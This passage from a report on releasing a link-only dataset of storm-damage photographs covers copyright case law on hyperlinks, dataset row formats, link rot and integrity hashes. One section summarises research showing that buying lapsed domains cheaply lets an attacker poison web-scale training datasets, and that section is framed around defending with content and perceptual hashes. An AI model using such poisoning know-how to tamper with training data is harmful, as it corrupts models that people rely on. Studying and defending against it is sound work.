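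All three judges refused to depart from the CJEU's case law. CJEU rulings from before the end of 2020 still bind the lower courts, and the Court of Appeal can depart from them but should rarely do so. Lord Justice Arnold noted that Parliament hadn't changed the relevant section of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, and that the right comes from international treaties, which countries should try to interpret consistently. Abandoning the GS Media rule might not have helped TuneIn, because a court could then have decided that linking to any unauthorised copy infringes. *VG Bild-Kunst* came too late to be binding, but Arnold called it "highly persuasive".

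The judges also had to address the apparent conflict between *Svensson* and *Renckhoff*. The trial judge, Mr Justice Birss, had called the two rulings "flatly contradictory" on their face. He sensibly reconciled them by asking which public the owner had in mind for the particular kind of later use. An owner who puts a picture on an open page can expect anyone to link to it, but hasn't agreed to people posting copies elsewhere.

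TuneIn lost on the foreign stations that had no UK licence. At most, the copyright owners had accepted that the broadcasts would reach local listeners and people who came through ordinary links or search engines. TuneIn was aimed at the UK, sorted stations by genre and location, recommended them to individual users and played them on its own pages with its own adverts. The Court of Appeal agreed with Birss that this was a different kind of communication to a new public.

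A photographer couldn't show that the storm list infringes just by pointing out that, like TuneIn, it gathers material from many places and sorts it into categories. TuneIn did the same with stations licensed in the UK, and its links to those stations didn't infringe. The storm list also looks much more like a collection of ordinary links than a radio service, because it plays nothing and shows no adverts.

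The comparison is stronger for a picture that an agency has licensed to a German newspaper for German readers only. If Leeds aims its list at UK researchers, the agency could argue that these researchers are a new public. It would still have to explain why the list differs from the ordinary links that owners are supposed to expect.

### Sorting the 200,000 addresses

The team can't give one answer for the entire file, but it could sort the addresses into the four groups below. The answer for each group should be much the same in Leeds and Hamburg, because the UK and Germany apply essentially the same rules to links.

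| Where the link leads | Number of addresses | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| An open page where the owner posted or authorised the picture | 176,000 | No infringement |
| An open page with an unauthorised copy | 6,000 | No infringement by a non-profit team unless it knew or should have known; a court would presume that a team publishing for profit knew |
| A page behind a login or paywall | 8,000 | No infringement if the link stops at the login page; infringement if it lets strangers in |
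| A site that tries to block hotlinking or scraping | 10,000 | No infringement if the site only states a ban; uncertain or likely infringement if the link gets round an effective technical block |

The 6,000 unauthorised copies are the hardest to find. The Leeds team may know from a small sample that about 3% of the collection consists of reposts without knowing which links lead to them. This general awareness probably doesn't meet the GS Media test, which concerns knowledge about the work behind a link. But the team ought to know that a wallpaper site's pictures are unauthorised if they still carry an agency's watermark. It certainly knows once a photographer has written to it about a particular address.

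TuneIn tried to rebut the presumption with forms in which radio stations promised that they had licences. The Court of Appeal agreed that this failed, partly because TuneIn knew that many stations had never given such a promise. It also wasn't enough for TuneIn to say that it didn't know particular stations were operating unlawfully. A company that publishes the storm list should therefore check its sources and keep records, since a disclaimer saying "we assume all images are authorised" would do very little to rebut the presumption.

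It isn't clear whether a company that gives away a list of links is posting them for profit. The CJEU's wording refers to the purpose of posting the links, but GeenStijl didn't charge its readers either. A court will probably apply the presumption to a company that releases a free list to attract customers.

Most links to pictures behind a login are harmless because outsiders see only a request for a password. But some sites give subscribers addresses that contain an access code, and anyone who has the complete address can open the picture. Publishing 8,000 such addresses would give anyone online access to pictures meant for paying customers. The team can find most of them by opening every address in a browser that isn't logged in to anything, then checking the ones that work against its record of which pictures came from subscriptions.

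**Hotlinking** means loading an image into a page from somebody else's server. The browser's request usually identifies the page it came from, so the server can refuse requests from other websites. *VG Bild-Kunst* suggests that Leeds's browsing page would infringe copyright if it bypassed such a block.

The law is less clear when a spreadsheet lists the bare address of an image file. When a user opens the address directly, there is no referring page for the server to check, so many blocks on embedding let the request through. The copyright owner could argue that the list defeats a measure meant to keep the image on one site. The team releasing the dataset could reply that any visitor to that site can open the same address, and that the measure restricts only embedding. The team has the better argument, but it could avoid the dispute by listing the address of the page instead of the image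 file.

**Scraping bans** matter less to whether a link infringes copyright. A site can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away, but the file doesn't stop anyone from opening the picture, so it isn't an effective restriction on access. If a site has a technical barrier against automated visitors, a link normally leads to that barrier and causes a problem only if it lets people bypass it. A ban can still matter a great deal to a company that later uses the list of links to download the pictures, because the ban may be a valid opt-out from data mining.

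None of this applies if the team only emails the list to two reviewers, since two named people aren't a public.

### Is the publisher liable for what downloaders do?

Photographers could object that most of these cases are about people watching, reading or listening. Hardly anyone will use the storm list to look at pictures of roofs. Its publisher expects users to run software that copies all 200,000 of them, and some users won't have the right to make those copies.

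People who download in bulk should not count as a new public merely because the photographers had only ordinary visitors in mind. The Court of Appeal rejected a similar argument about TuneIn's Pro app, which let listeners record what they heard. The record companies said they hadn't taken recording into account when they licensed the UK stations, but the record button didn't change who the listeners were. Listeners who recorded songs therefore infringed the reproduction right unless an exception covered them. The same reasoning should apply to somebody who follows a link and saves the photograph.

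TuneIn was still liable for its users' recordings, so this doesn't fully answer the objection. The relevant UK rules are authorisation and joint liability.

To **authorise** an infringement is to grant, or purport to grant, the right to commit it. According to the Court of Appeal, enabling or encouraging infringement isn't enough. Courts consider the relationship between the supplier and the infringer, whether the thing supplied is the means of infringement, and whether infringement is inevitable. They also consider how much control the supplier keeps and whether it has tried to prevent infringement.

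The two most helpful cases on authorising copying reached opposite results. In 1988 the House of Lords held that Amstrad hadn't authorised its customers' copying by selling a machine that could easily copy one cassette onto another. TuneIn had authorised its users' recording, because its app combined a recorder with a selected range of stations. Users would reasonably have thought they had bought the app to record those stations, and TuneIn could switch off recording for any station.

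Like TuneIn, the storm list directs users to particular works. But Leeds doesn't supply a recorder and, like Amstrad, it can't control what people do with the list after they download it. Some infringement is probably inevitable, because UK companies have no exception for commercial training, but inevitable infringement alone didn't make Amstrad liable. Leeds also has an obvious lawful use in mind, since researchers can copy the pictures under section 29A. On balance, a court probably wouldn't find that publishing the list authorises users to infringe.

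Leeds could weaken this defence through careless wording. If the download page says "free for commercial use" without explaining that this covers only the addresses and labels, a start-up might think it has permission to copy the photographs. Such wording comes close to purporting to grant a right that Leeds doesn't have. Supplying a program that fetches every picture with one command, whatever the user's purpose, would also make the release look more like TuneIn's app.

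A publisher is **jointly liable** for another person's act only if the publisher assists the act, the two share a common design that it will happen, and the act is unlawful. In *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024), the UK Supreme Court added that such a helper must know the essential facts that make the act unlawful.

A university usually has no common design with a stranger who downloads its file. The photographers would have a much stronger claim if a member of the Leeds team helped a UK start-up fix its download software so that it could copy all 200,000 pictures, knowing that the start-up was building a commercial product and had no licences. They would also have a much stronger claim against a company that sold the list to UK developers for £20,000 as "ready for commercial training".

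Liability also depends on where the user copies the images. If an American company downloads them to a server in the United States, making those copies doesn't infringe UK copyright, so Leeds can't be liable under UK law for authorising or joining in a UK infringement.

EU law sometimes treats people who help communicate a work as communicating it themselves. In the *Pirate Bay* case, which the Court of Appeal describes, the operators of a file-sharing site indexed files that led users to films and music the operators hadn't uploaded themselves. They also sorted the files by category and deleted ones that no longer worked. The CJEU held that the operators were communicating the works to the public. People who maintain a link dataset well do some of the same things. But the *Pirate Bay* operators couldn't have been unaware that their site gave access to works published without permission,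 whereas most of the storm list leads to pictures that their owners have put online.

National liability rules can allow a claim for unlawful conduct over links that don't infringe copyright. Before the GS Media case reached the CJEU, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had decided that GeenStijl's links didn't infringe copyright. It still found that GS Media had acted unlawfully towards Sanoma, because the links encouraged people to view illegally posted photographs that would otherwise have been hard to find (as the CJEU recounts).

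That reasoning would suit a list designed to help people find copies of agency pictures without their watermarks, but it fits the storm list poorly because nearly all the links lead to authorised pictures and the few reposts were included by accident. The Amsterdam ruling also concerned illegal uploads, so it doesn't show that a publisher of links is liable when users make unlawful copies of pictures that were lawfully online. The Hamburg partner would have to consider German rules on helping others to infringe, which may set a different threshold for liability.

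The objection is therefore serious for a publisher that sells to infringing users or helps them directly, but fairly weak for a university that publishes a free research list with accurate terms. However, no court seems to have decided the point for a link dataset.

### What the LAION case did not decide

*Kneschke v LAION* concerned the best-known link dataset, and the photographer lost twice. But he sued over the download, as the law firm Härting explains, so the case is not a precedent on publishing links.

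Kneschke didn't ask the courts to stop LAION from linking to his picture, so they had no need to apply *Svensson* or *GS Media*. Hogan Lovells mention both the creation and publication of the dataset in their summary of the appeal court's reasoning on research. Publication may help to show what LAION was trying to achieve, but the research exception can't authorise a communication to the public that would otherwise infringe. The Federal Court of Justice's ruling on 17 December is also unlikely to settle whether publishing the links infringes copyright.

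In the first judgment, as Pesch notes, the regional court regarded LAION's free release as non-commercial even if companies use the dataset. The court was interpreting the German research exception, but a university could use similar reasoning to argue that, under GS Media, it isn't posting links for profit.

### What else is in the file

Even if every link is lawful, other material in the file may not be. Captions are the most likely problem, because a longer one may have its own copyright. The cases on links don't apply to captions, because Leeds would be publishing the words themselves. The mining exceptions don't cover publication either.

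Suppose 30,000 of the 200,000 rows contain a full agency caption. Leeds could replace those captions with its own labels, or with keywords such as "chimney, collapsed, terraced house". Other researchers who need the original captions can use software to collect them from the linked pages, under whatever exception covers those researchers. A file name in an address, such as `storm-roof-2.jpg`, is too short to cause much concern.

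**Thumbnails** need permission as well. In the GS Media dispute, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that GeenStijl had infringed copyright by posting part of one of the photographs, although it thought the links were lawful. The library in *VG Bild-Kunst* was seeking a licence for its thumbnails, and the CJEU considered a change of size irrelevant as long as people could still perceive the original elements of the work. A picture 100 pixels wide can easily show a house without its roof, so Leeds should leave thumbnails out unless the picture's licence allows them. To let people browse small pictures, it could embed the originals and shrink them on the user's screen, provided this didn't get round any technical protection.

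Somebody else may own the **selection of entries**. If 40,000 addresses and captions come from one agency's archive, the agency could claim that Leeds is publishing a substantial part of its database, even if the individual photographs are freely available. The UK's research exception for databases covers extracting the material, but doesn't clearly let Leeds publish it afterwards. If Leeds makes its list by filtering an existing link dataset, it should also check that dataset's licence.

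The team may also have rights in its selection of pictures. Using software to save every storm picture it finds involves few creative choices, but picking 2,000 pictures to illustrate different kinds of damage involves many more. The university can license those rights along with its labels, but a Creative Commons licence on the list does not cover the photographs.

### What each downloader has to establish

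Lawfully publishing a link doesn't give anyone a licence to copy the picture it points to. Anyone who downloads the picture makes a new copy and needs their own legal basis for doing so, even if Leeds collected the same picture lawfully.

The exception for temporary copies is unlikely to provide a defence. In *LAION*, the Hamburg Regional Court refused to apply it to copies made for compiling lists of addresses (Pukas and Nordemann, 2024, *German Regional Court (Landgericht) of Hamburg paves the way*). The exception may not cover viewing an unauthorised copy either, since the EU Court of Justice held in *Filmspeler* that it didn't protect people who streamed films from illegal sources (Cederlund and Malovic, 2017, *The Authors' Take*).

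What a downloader has to show depends on who it is and where its machines are:

| Who downloads the pictures | Possible legal basis | What the downloader must establish |
|---|---|---|
| PhD student in York | Section 29A CDPA | The research is non-commercial, access is lawful and the available credits accompany the copies |
| Start-up in Leeds training a commercial product | No mining exception | The owners have given permission, for instance through a suitable open licence |
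| Public university in Munich | Article 3 of the DSM Directive | The copying is for scientific research and access is lawful |
| Start-up in Berlin | Article 4 of the DSM Directive | Access is lawful and the owner hasn't opted out |
| Company using a server in the United States | US fair use | The use is fair under US law |

The downloader can't rely on the answers that applied to Leeds. Leeds may have had a newspaper subscription that the student in York doesn't have. Leeds also had no reason to check for opt-outs, because section 29A has no opt-out, but the Berlin start-up has to check every site. Even if the list records which sites had opted out in December 2026, that record won't be enough for a download in June 2028.

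A newspaper can also replace the photograph at a listed address with a different one, which may have another owner and different terms of use. The downloader therefore has to confirm that the file is still the one originally listed before relying on any credit or licence recorded in the list.

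## Building a dataset of links that others can still use

Downloaders can check that a file is still the picture Leeds listed only if Leeds publishes something to compare it with. Early link datasets contained little more than an address and a few words of text for each picture. People who used them years later got fewer pictures than the dataset's name indicated, and couldn't tell which ones had changed. A better list will show users which pictures are missing, though it can't stop websites from deleting them.

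### How the format developed

ImageNet originally offered anyone a plain text list of image addresses sorted by category, in addition to the files it gave to researchers who accepted its terms. The ImageNet team said it didn't own the copyright in the pictures.

Google released Conceptual Captions, usually called CC3M, in 2018 without the image files. Each of its 3.3 million rows contains an image address and a caption adapted from alt-text, the description a web page provides for readers who can't see a picture. Conceptual 12M, or CC12M, followed in 2021 with 12.4 million similar rows. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) give storage costs, privacy and copyright as the reasons maintainers publish addresses instead of images, and cite CC12M as a case where copyright was the reason.

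LAION-400M, also from 2021, added each picture's dimensions and a score for how well the text matched it. LAION put the list under an open licence but noted that the pictures remained under their own copyright. The next version, LAION-5B, included a score estimating whether each picture had a watermark. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, checked 1,308 LAION-5B pictures by hand and found watermarks on 176. At the usual threshold, the watermark score missed about half of the watermarked pictures, and about two-thirds of the pictures it flagged had no watermark. A score like this would be an unreliable way for the storm team to keep agency pictures out.

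DataComp's CommonPool (2023) is larger still. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson et al., 2025) describes how the dataset's curators took image addresses and alt-text from web snapshots made between 2014 and 2022, downloaded 16.8 billion pictures and filtered them to 12.8 billion. The published table contains each picture's address, text, size and hash, and the position of any faces so that the download script can blur them. Its Creative Commons licence allows commercial use but covers only the table. The curators say they don't condone using the dataset to train deployed models, but the licence doesn't prevent it.

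Recent projects still work this way. *DEJIMA* (2025), a Japanese dataset of pictures and descriptions, planned to release addresses and annotations but no image files, citing the licensing terms of the original web data. *CHICO* (de Oliveira and Costa, 2026) did the same for 83,852 pictures from Europeana, a portal for European museums, libraries and archives, and included a checksum, or content hash, for each picture. De Oliveira and Costa chose openly licensed records, so they could probably have shared many of the files, but they left users to follow each record's terms.

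The storm project most closely resembles Incidents1M, a collection of more than a million disaster photographs in 43 categories. Giano, Severini and colleagues (2026) report in *Theia* that the dataset's public release contains labels and links but no images, because of copyright and bandwidth.

Lee and colleagues object that this practice lets curators pass responsibility for the images to users, who may assume that somebody has already dealt with permission. The objection is fair, but Leeds can easily answer it by putting a notice beside the download button saying that the list gives nobody a right to copy the photographs.

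### What each row should contain

The row below uses invented addresses. It describes the newspaper picture that Leeds credited to J. Smith.

| Field | Sample value | Why a user needs it |
|---|---|---|
| ID | 048213 | To name the picture in a paper or a complaint |
| Image address | `img.northnews.example/2026/roof-2.jpg` | To download the file |
| Page address | `northnews.example/friday-storm` | To find the terms, the credit and any opt-out |
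| Credit | J. Smith, North News | To acknowledge the photographer, as UK law requires |
| Label | Roof lost | To train or test a classifier |
| Split | Training | To keep training and test pictures apart |
| Dimensions | 1600 × 1067 pixels | To spot a smaller or cropped version |
| Download date | 5 December 2026, 14:32 UTC | To know which version of the page Leeds saw |
| Content hash (SHA-256) | `9f2c…41ab`, 64 characters in full | To confirm that the file is identical |
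| Perceptual hash | `c3d1e0f0b49a8e27` | To recognise the picture after resizing |
| Opt-out status | None found on the download date | To start a fresh check |

Many datasets leave out the address of the page where each image appeared. CommonPool's curators extracted only each image's address and accompanying text. Lee and colleagues looked at the 50 web domains that supplied the most pictures in an English-language part of CommonPool. Of the samples from those domains, 27.1% came from content delivery networks, which store files for other websites, and 18.6% came from website hosting services. If an image's address is at a cloud provider, a Berlin start-up can't tell from it which newspaper published the picture, so it can't read that newspaper's terms. The page address is also the best place to look if the image file moves.

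The hashes shouldn't raise a copyright problem of their own, because nobody could turn them back into recognisable photographs. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes and a typical perceptual hash is eight, compared with about 4,000 for the features that Leeds might publish.

Leeds can also use perceptual hashes when it divides the pictures into training and test sets. De Oliveira and Costa kept related records together, but they matched only identical identifiers, addresses and hashes, so they warn that visually similar pictures may appear in both sets. If the same collapsed chimney is in the training set at full size and in the test set as a smaller copy, the classifier gets credit for recognising a picture it was trained on.

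### Rebuilding the images

Users normally turn the list back into pictures with img2dataset, a free program. Carlini and colleagues bought some lapsed web domains that appeared in these datasets and monitored the traffic for a year. The browser name built into img2dataset accounted for 77% of the requests. A user of the storm list could run something like this:

```
img2dataset --url_list=storm.parquet --input_format=parquet \
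  --url_col=image_url --caption_col=label \
  --save_additional_columns='["id","page_url","content_hash"]' \
  --output_folder=storm --resize_mode=no --skip_reencode=True \
  --compute_hash=sha256 --retries=2
```

The program reads the address in each row, downloads the picture and saves it with its label. It also records the status of the download, any error message and the hash of the file it received. Users should keep these records because they show which pictures are missing.

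The download settings affect which pictures a user gets and what they look like. According to its documentation page on PyPI, *img2dataset* by default shrinks every picture to 256 by 256 pixels and adds white borders. It also waits ten seconds for a server and doesn't retry. A user who sets it to retry twice will probably get more pictures from the same list on the same day than one who keeps the defaults. Leeds should therefore publish the full command and the program's version with the list.

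The program can download about 1,350 pictures a second on one machine, so the storm list would take two and a half minutes. But 40,000 of those pictures might come from one agency, whose server could treat the sudden traffic as an attack. Shuffling the list first spreads the requests over many sites, and using fewer simultaneous connections slows the requests down.

By default, img2dataset skips a picture if the server's reply contains any of the opt-outs `noai`, `noimageai`, `noindex` or `noimageindex`. Hong and colleagues found in 2025 that it didn't check robots.txt, so the Berlin start-up would need other software for that. The default filter is too strict for the PhD student in York, because it leaves out pictures that she may lawfully copy under section 29A. She can switch it off, but she should report that she did, since her collection will then differ from other people's.

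### How quickly links disappear

Link rot is the gradual loss of pictures as their addresses stop working. Newspapers redesign their websites, bloggers stop paying for theirs, and photographers take pictures down. When Hong and colleagues downloaded a 12.8-million-picture sample of CommonPool in April 2025, 21.4% of the links failed, although all of them had worked when the curators built the dataset in March 2023. Of the failed links, 35.4% were dead, and the server refused 19.0%. Some of the refused pictures still opened in a browser, so the cause was apparently websites blocking the download program rather than link rot.

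The longest measurements come from text. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) built a dataset from 26 crawls of German university websites. They released it as an index because they consider EU law on redistributing a collection much less settled than the law on mining one. On 3 August 2026, they tried to download 20,000 randomly sampled pages and PDFs from the index, obeying each site's current robots.txt.

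| What the links led to | Last known to work | Tested | Share still downloadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M pictures (Carlini and colleagues) | 2018 | 2023 | 88% |
| CommonPool pictures (Hong and colleagues) | March 2023 | April 2025 | 79% |
| University web pages (Idahl and colleagues) | February 2013 | August 2026 | 19% |
| University web pages (Idahl and colleagues) | June 2025 | August 2026 | 75% |
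| University PDFs (Idahl and colleagues) | February 2013 | August 2026 | 18% |
| University PDFs (Idahl and colleagues) | June 2025 | August 2026 | 83% |

These figures allow a rough forecast for the storm list. If a fraction r of the remaining links fails each year, a list of N links will have N(1−r)^t working links after t years. If a share s of links survived for t years, then r = 1 − s^(1/t). For CommonPool, s is 0.786 and t is 25 months, or about 2.08 years, so r is about 10.9% a year. The CC3M measurement gives about 2.55% a year.

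| Years after release | Pictures left at 2.55% a year | Pictures left at 10.9% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195,000 | 178,000 |
| 3 | 185,000 | 141,000 |
| 5 | 176,000 | 112,000 |
| 10 | 154,000 | 63,000 |

The higher rate is the safer one to plan with. It is more recent, and it is close to the long-run average of about 11.5% a year for the university pages from 2013. CC3M has also shrunk a lot since 2023. *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* (2026) reports a download with 1,666,040 unique pictures, about half of the original 3.3 million. Link rot may not explain the whole difference, because download settings also affect the count and websites may now block more automated visitors.

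The formula assumes that links fail at a constant rate, which they probably don't. About 14 months after June 2025, a quarter of the university pages from that month were gone, a loss of roughly 22% a year. At that rate, only about 4% of the 2013 pages would have survived, but 19% did. Many pages seem to disappear early, while the rest last much longer. Leeds should therefore test its own list after a year instead of relying on a rate measured on another list.

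### Which pictures go missing

Pictures tend to disappear a whole website at a time. In the CommonPool test, 1.5 million of the 2.7 million failed links belonged to domains from which nothing downloaded. One of those domains had supplied 0.4% of the sample and now showed a login screen. A user who lost 88,000 storm pictures at random would still have 112,000 and could train a decent classifier. But if a regional newspaper closes, the storm list might lose 5,000 pictures of a single flood, including nearly all the list's pictures of flooded basements.

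The measured differences between lost and surviving pictures are fairly small. Hong and colleagues compared 1,000 of each and found that the lost pictures were on average larger, showed more faces and matched their captions slightly better. Such small differences are reassuring for a general collection, but averages over millions of unrelated pictures are weak evidence about a dataset whose categories come from different kinds of website.

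Suppose 60,000 of the storm pictures show damage and come mostly from news sites and blogs, while the other 140,000 show intact buildings and come mostly from council pages. If the first group loses 15% of its links each year and the second loses 5%, about 26,600 pictures of damaged buildings and 108,300 of intact ones remain after five years. The share showing damage falls from 30% to about 20%.

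This changes the results even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose it correctly identifies 80% of damaged buildings and 95% of intact ones. If the test set has the same mix as the collection, the classifier's overall accuracy rises from 90.5% to 92.0% over five years because a larger share of the test images show intact buildings, which are easier to classify. A classifier trained on the remaining images may also be worse at spotting damage, since they include fewer than half as many examples of it.

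Checking links before release doesn't prevent this kind of bias. De Oliveira and Costa started with 100,000 random records and kept the 60,397 that had at least one usable picture. Natural-history specimens already made up about 40% of the random sample, and their share rose because natural-history collections more often supplied direct links to image files. De Oliveira and Costa therefore warn that the result doesn't represent Europeana as a whole.

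Replacing dead links with working ones can hide how many images have been lost. When Giano and colleagues collected 100,000 pictures from Incidents1M, their software tried another link each time a download failed permanently, drawing on about 1.7 million remaining links. It saved each picture under a temporary name until the download was complete, to keep broken files and error pages out of the collection. This is a sensible way to get enough training data, but it makes an experiment hard to repeat because another team that runs the same software a year later will get a different 100,000 pictures.

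The problem already appears in published research. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) used copies of CC3M and CC12M saved in 2021, with 2.9 million and 10.9 million pictures. The paper with the fresh downloads, published a month later, had 1.67 million and 7.28 million. Both papers use the same dataset names, but the first had 74% more pictures in CC3M and 50% more in CC12M. Comparisons within each paper are still fair because each used the same pictures throughout, but a reader comparing scores between the papers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the method. Both papers disclose the loss, although the later one describes a collection that has shrunk by half as having "slightly fewer" samples.

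### When an address serves a different picture

A working link may no longer lead to the original photograph. Often the change is trivial, such as a newspaper compressing its pictures more heavily. Sometimes the site returns a grey "image unavailable" box, which the download program saves as if it were the photograph. If the links in 800 rows labelled "roof lost" all return that box, the classifier will learn to label the box "roof lost".

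Such changes are common. Carlini and colleagues compared LAION-400M at its release in November 2021 with downloads they made in April and August 2022. Out of about 408 million pictures, they counted 175 million that had changed by April and 183 million by August. Their strict test would have counted many harmless edits as changes, so these figures don't mean that nearly half of the pictures had become useless.

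Their main concern was deliberate tampering. When a website's owner stops renewing its domain name, anyone can buy the name and decide what appears at its old addresses, but the dataset still pairs those addresses with the original labels. In 2022, lapsed domains accounted for 0.71% of LAION-400M, 1.04% of CC3M and 6.48% of PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010. Domains can also lapse before a dataset is released. COYO-700M's 747 million pictures took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it came out, 0.1% of them were already on lapsed domains that a buyer could get for less than $1,000 in total.

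The researchers calculated that controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M would have cost $60. In a private simulation, they altered only 1,000 of 400 million pictures, and the resulting model misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. They found no sign that anyone had done this in practice. The one suspicious domain in CC3M belonged to a speculator who was showing adverts.

Accidental replacement is therefore the more likely problem for the storm list. If it had the same share of lapsed domains as LAION-400M, about 1,400 of the 200,000 pictures would be affected, and most of those would fail to load. But a classifier that insurers or councils rely on is a more attractive target than most research models, so it is worth protecting against tampering too.

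The researchers warned the maintainers, and CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B now have SHA-256 hashes of their images. They also added a checking option to img2dataset. But this option is still off by default, and three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Publishing hashes isn't enough if nobody checks them. PubFig and another old face dataset, FaceScrub, had hashes years earlier, but nearly all the download scripts people wrote for those datasets didn't check them.

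### What the two hashes can detect

A content hash such as SHA-256 is a number computed from every byte of a file. Identical files always have the same hash. If a single byte changes, the new hash looks unrelated to the old one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, so a match shows that the user has the same file that Leeds labelled.

A mismatch is much less informative, because recompressing a picture changes its hash, just as replacing it with an advert does. Carlini and colleagues compared the original CC3M files from 2018 with a new download in 2023. Of the 2.9 million pictures still online, only 1.1 million had the same hash. If the storm list changed at the same rate, 176,000 of its pictures would still be online after five years. A strict check would accept only 67,000 of them and reject 109,000, many of which would probably still show the same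 roofs.

A perceptual hash can still match a picture after small changes because it describes what the picture looks like. One common method shrinks the picture, converts it to grey, and measures its broad patterns of light and dark. It then records each of 64 measurements as a one or a zero, depending on whether it is above or below the median. Resizing a photograph might change two or three of these digits, while an unrelated picture would differ in about 32.

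A perceptual hash check offers little protection against a determined attacker, who can design a harmful picture to have the same hash as the original. It can also miss a small edit that matters, such as a retouched crack.

The storm list should include both kinds of hash. A user can accept every file whose content hash matches, then compare the perceptual hashes of the rest. A sensible rule might be to keep only pictures whose perceptual hashes differ in no more than six of the 64 bits, after checking a few hundred by eye. The user should leave img2dataset's checking option off for this, as in the command above, because it discards every file that doesn't match exactly. Anyone training a classifier for real emergencies should switch it on and accept the smaller collection.

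Both checks require the user to download the file first, so if the address now serves somebody else's photograph, the user has briefly copied that photograph.

### Keeping results comparable

Maintaining the links helps a little. *VisoGender* (2023), a small dataset for measuring gender bias, came with a commitment to test its links every six months and a form for reporting broken ones. Leeds could do the same and publish dated reports of which addresses still work, though these wouldn't restore missing images. A basic test checks whether a file exists on the server without copying it, but finding changed pictures means downloading them again.

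The most dependable remedy is a fixed test set that someone keeps as files. If every classifier is tested on the same 20,000 pictures, the scores stay comparable even if the teams trained on different sets of links that still worked. Idahl and colleagues offer something similar for their text collection. Where the law allows, they may give named researchers temporary access to all of it to repeat a study, provided those researchers don't pass it on.

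The legal restrictions depend on who holds the files. Hamburg can share them within the limits of section 60d(4), while Leeds would have to test other people's classifiers itself. Either way, researchers depend on one institution to keep a server running and answer requests for years.

A public test set avoids that dependence if the pictures are free to share. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) stores its own copies of its images, which is possible because they are believed to be in the public domain. It points out that this keeps the dataset stable and spares museums and libraries the cost of serving the same files repeatedly. The storm team might find 5,000 suitable openly licensed photographs, enough to measure an accuracy of 90% to within about 0.8 percentage points, although amateur photographs may be easier or harder to classify than news pictures. The remaining legal risk is that some of the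 licences are false.

**Web archive addresses** may be a simpler answer for pages that have been archived. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, keeps dated copies that don't change when the original site does. Hong and colleagues looked up 1,000 of the failed CommonPool links and found records for 21.3%. At that rate, the archive would have records for about 19,000 of the 88,000 storm pictures lost after five years. Leeds could raise that share by asking the archive to save each page at the time of collection.

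Linking to archived copies carries the greatest legal uncertainty of the remedies considered here. An archive link keeps working after the photographer removes the original, so the photographer loses the control that the Court of Justice considered important in *Renckhoff*. The photographer usually hasn't authorised the archive's copy, and the team would know it was linking to an unauthorised one. A court could therefore treat 200,000 archive links much less favourably than 200,000 ordinary ones. Leeds should use archive links only for openly licensed pictures. It can still consult archived pages to check what a site's terms were on a particular date.

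The easiest remedy is to report results on the pictures that are still available. Every paper that uses the storm list can include the IDs of the downloaded pictures and the download date. This carries almost no legal risk, because an ID isn't a copy of the picture.

Later teams can compare their results with Leeds's much more accurately if Leeds also publishes its classifier's score for each of the 20,000 test pictures. Suppose that classifier gets 92% of them right, and a team in 2031 can download only 11,200. The new team's classifier gets 95% of those right, which looks like an improvement of three points. The team can use the published scores to work out how the old classifier did on the same 11,200 pictures, without running it. If it got 94% of them right, the real improvement is one point.

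The method can't show how either classifier would have done on the missing pictures. Researchers can correct for a change in class balance by calculating accuracy separately for damaged and intact buildings and combining the two figures in the original proportions. But if all the pictures of flooded basements have gone, researchers can't tell from the remaining pictures whether the new classifier recognises flooded basements.

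## Removing links and answering complaints after release

The storm list will shrink as websites close, but Leeds will sometimes have to remove links deliberately, for example when a photographer objects or a link turns out to lead to something illegal. Deleting a row takes seconds but doesn't affect copies that other people already have.

### What a deleted row leaves behind

Suppose Leeds deletes row 048213, the newspaper photograph by J. Smith, a year after releasing the list. The photograph stays on the newspaper's website, which Leeds never controlled. People who already downloaded the photograph keep their copies, and any classifier they trained on it works as before. Anyone with the old list can still use it to find the photograph.

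The deleted row may even survive on Leeds's own download page. In *Legal issue(s)*, a 2023 thread on the hosting site Hugging Face, alexjc objected that LAION kept its lists in a repository that preserves its history. Uploading a corrected file to such a repository leaves the old rows in an earlier version. A maintainer closed the thread without settling whether this broke data protection law. Leeds should check before release that its host lets it withdraw old versions. Leeds can do nothing about copies elsewhere, and LAION admits in *Questions, answered* that it can do nothing about past releases that circulate on file-sharing networks.

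Copies of a dataset can last for years after it goes offline. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, with about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people, and Duke University's DukeMTMC, which contained campus camera footage, both went offline in April 2019. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined a 20% sample of papers that cited the datasets or their derivatives. In papers from 2020, they counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC, which suggests totals of about 270 and 365 for that year. They consider their results lower bounds because they couldn't find every derivative.

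Most of this use involved derivatives, which other researchers had made by cropping, cleaning or relabelling the originals. *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020), a blog post, repeats a count of more than 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its withdrawal, 116 of them through derived datasets. MS-Celeb-1M is still in use seven years after its withdrawal. *MSConv* (2025) trained face recognition models on MS1MV3, a cleaned version with 5.1 million images, and *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) sampled 371,934 images from the same version for an audit. An audit is a reasonable use of a withdrawn dataset, since researchers need a copy to study its faults.

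Trained models are even harder to recall. Peng and colleagues found 21 code repositories offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and only three kept its restriction to non-commercial research. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes a similar problem with NudeNet, a dataset of more than 700,000 images for training nudity detectors. The Centre found nearly 680 images of minors that it knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful, and a file-sharing site that had offered the dataset since 2019 stopped supplying the images. Of 50 academic projects the Centre reviewed, 13 had used the dataset and 29 had used the classifier trained on it, which the removal did not change.

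These datasets contained image files. Old copies of a link dataset become less useful as the links stop working, but users can at any time download the images still available, keep them permanently and pass them on.

### A complaint about 350 photographs

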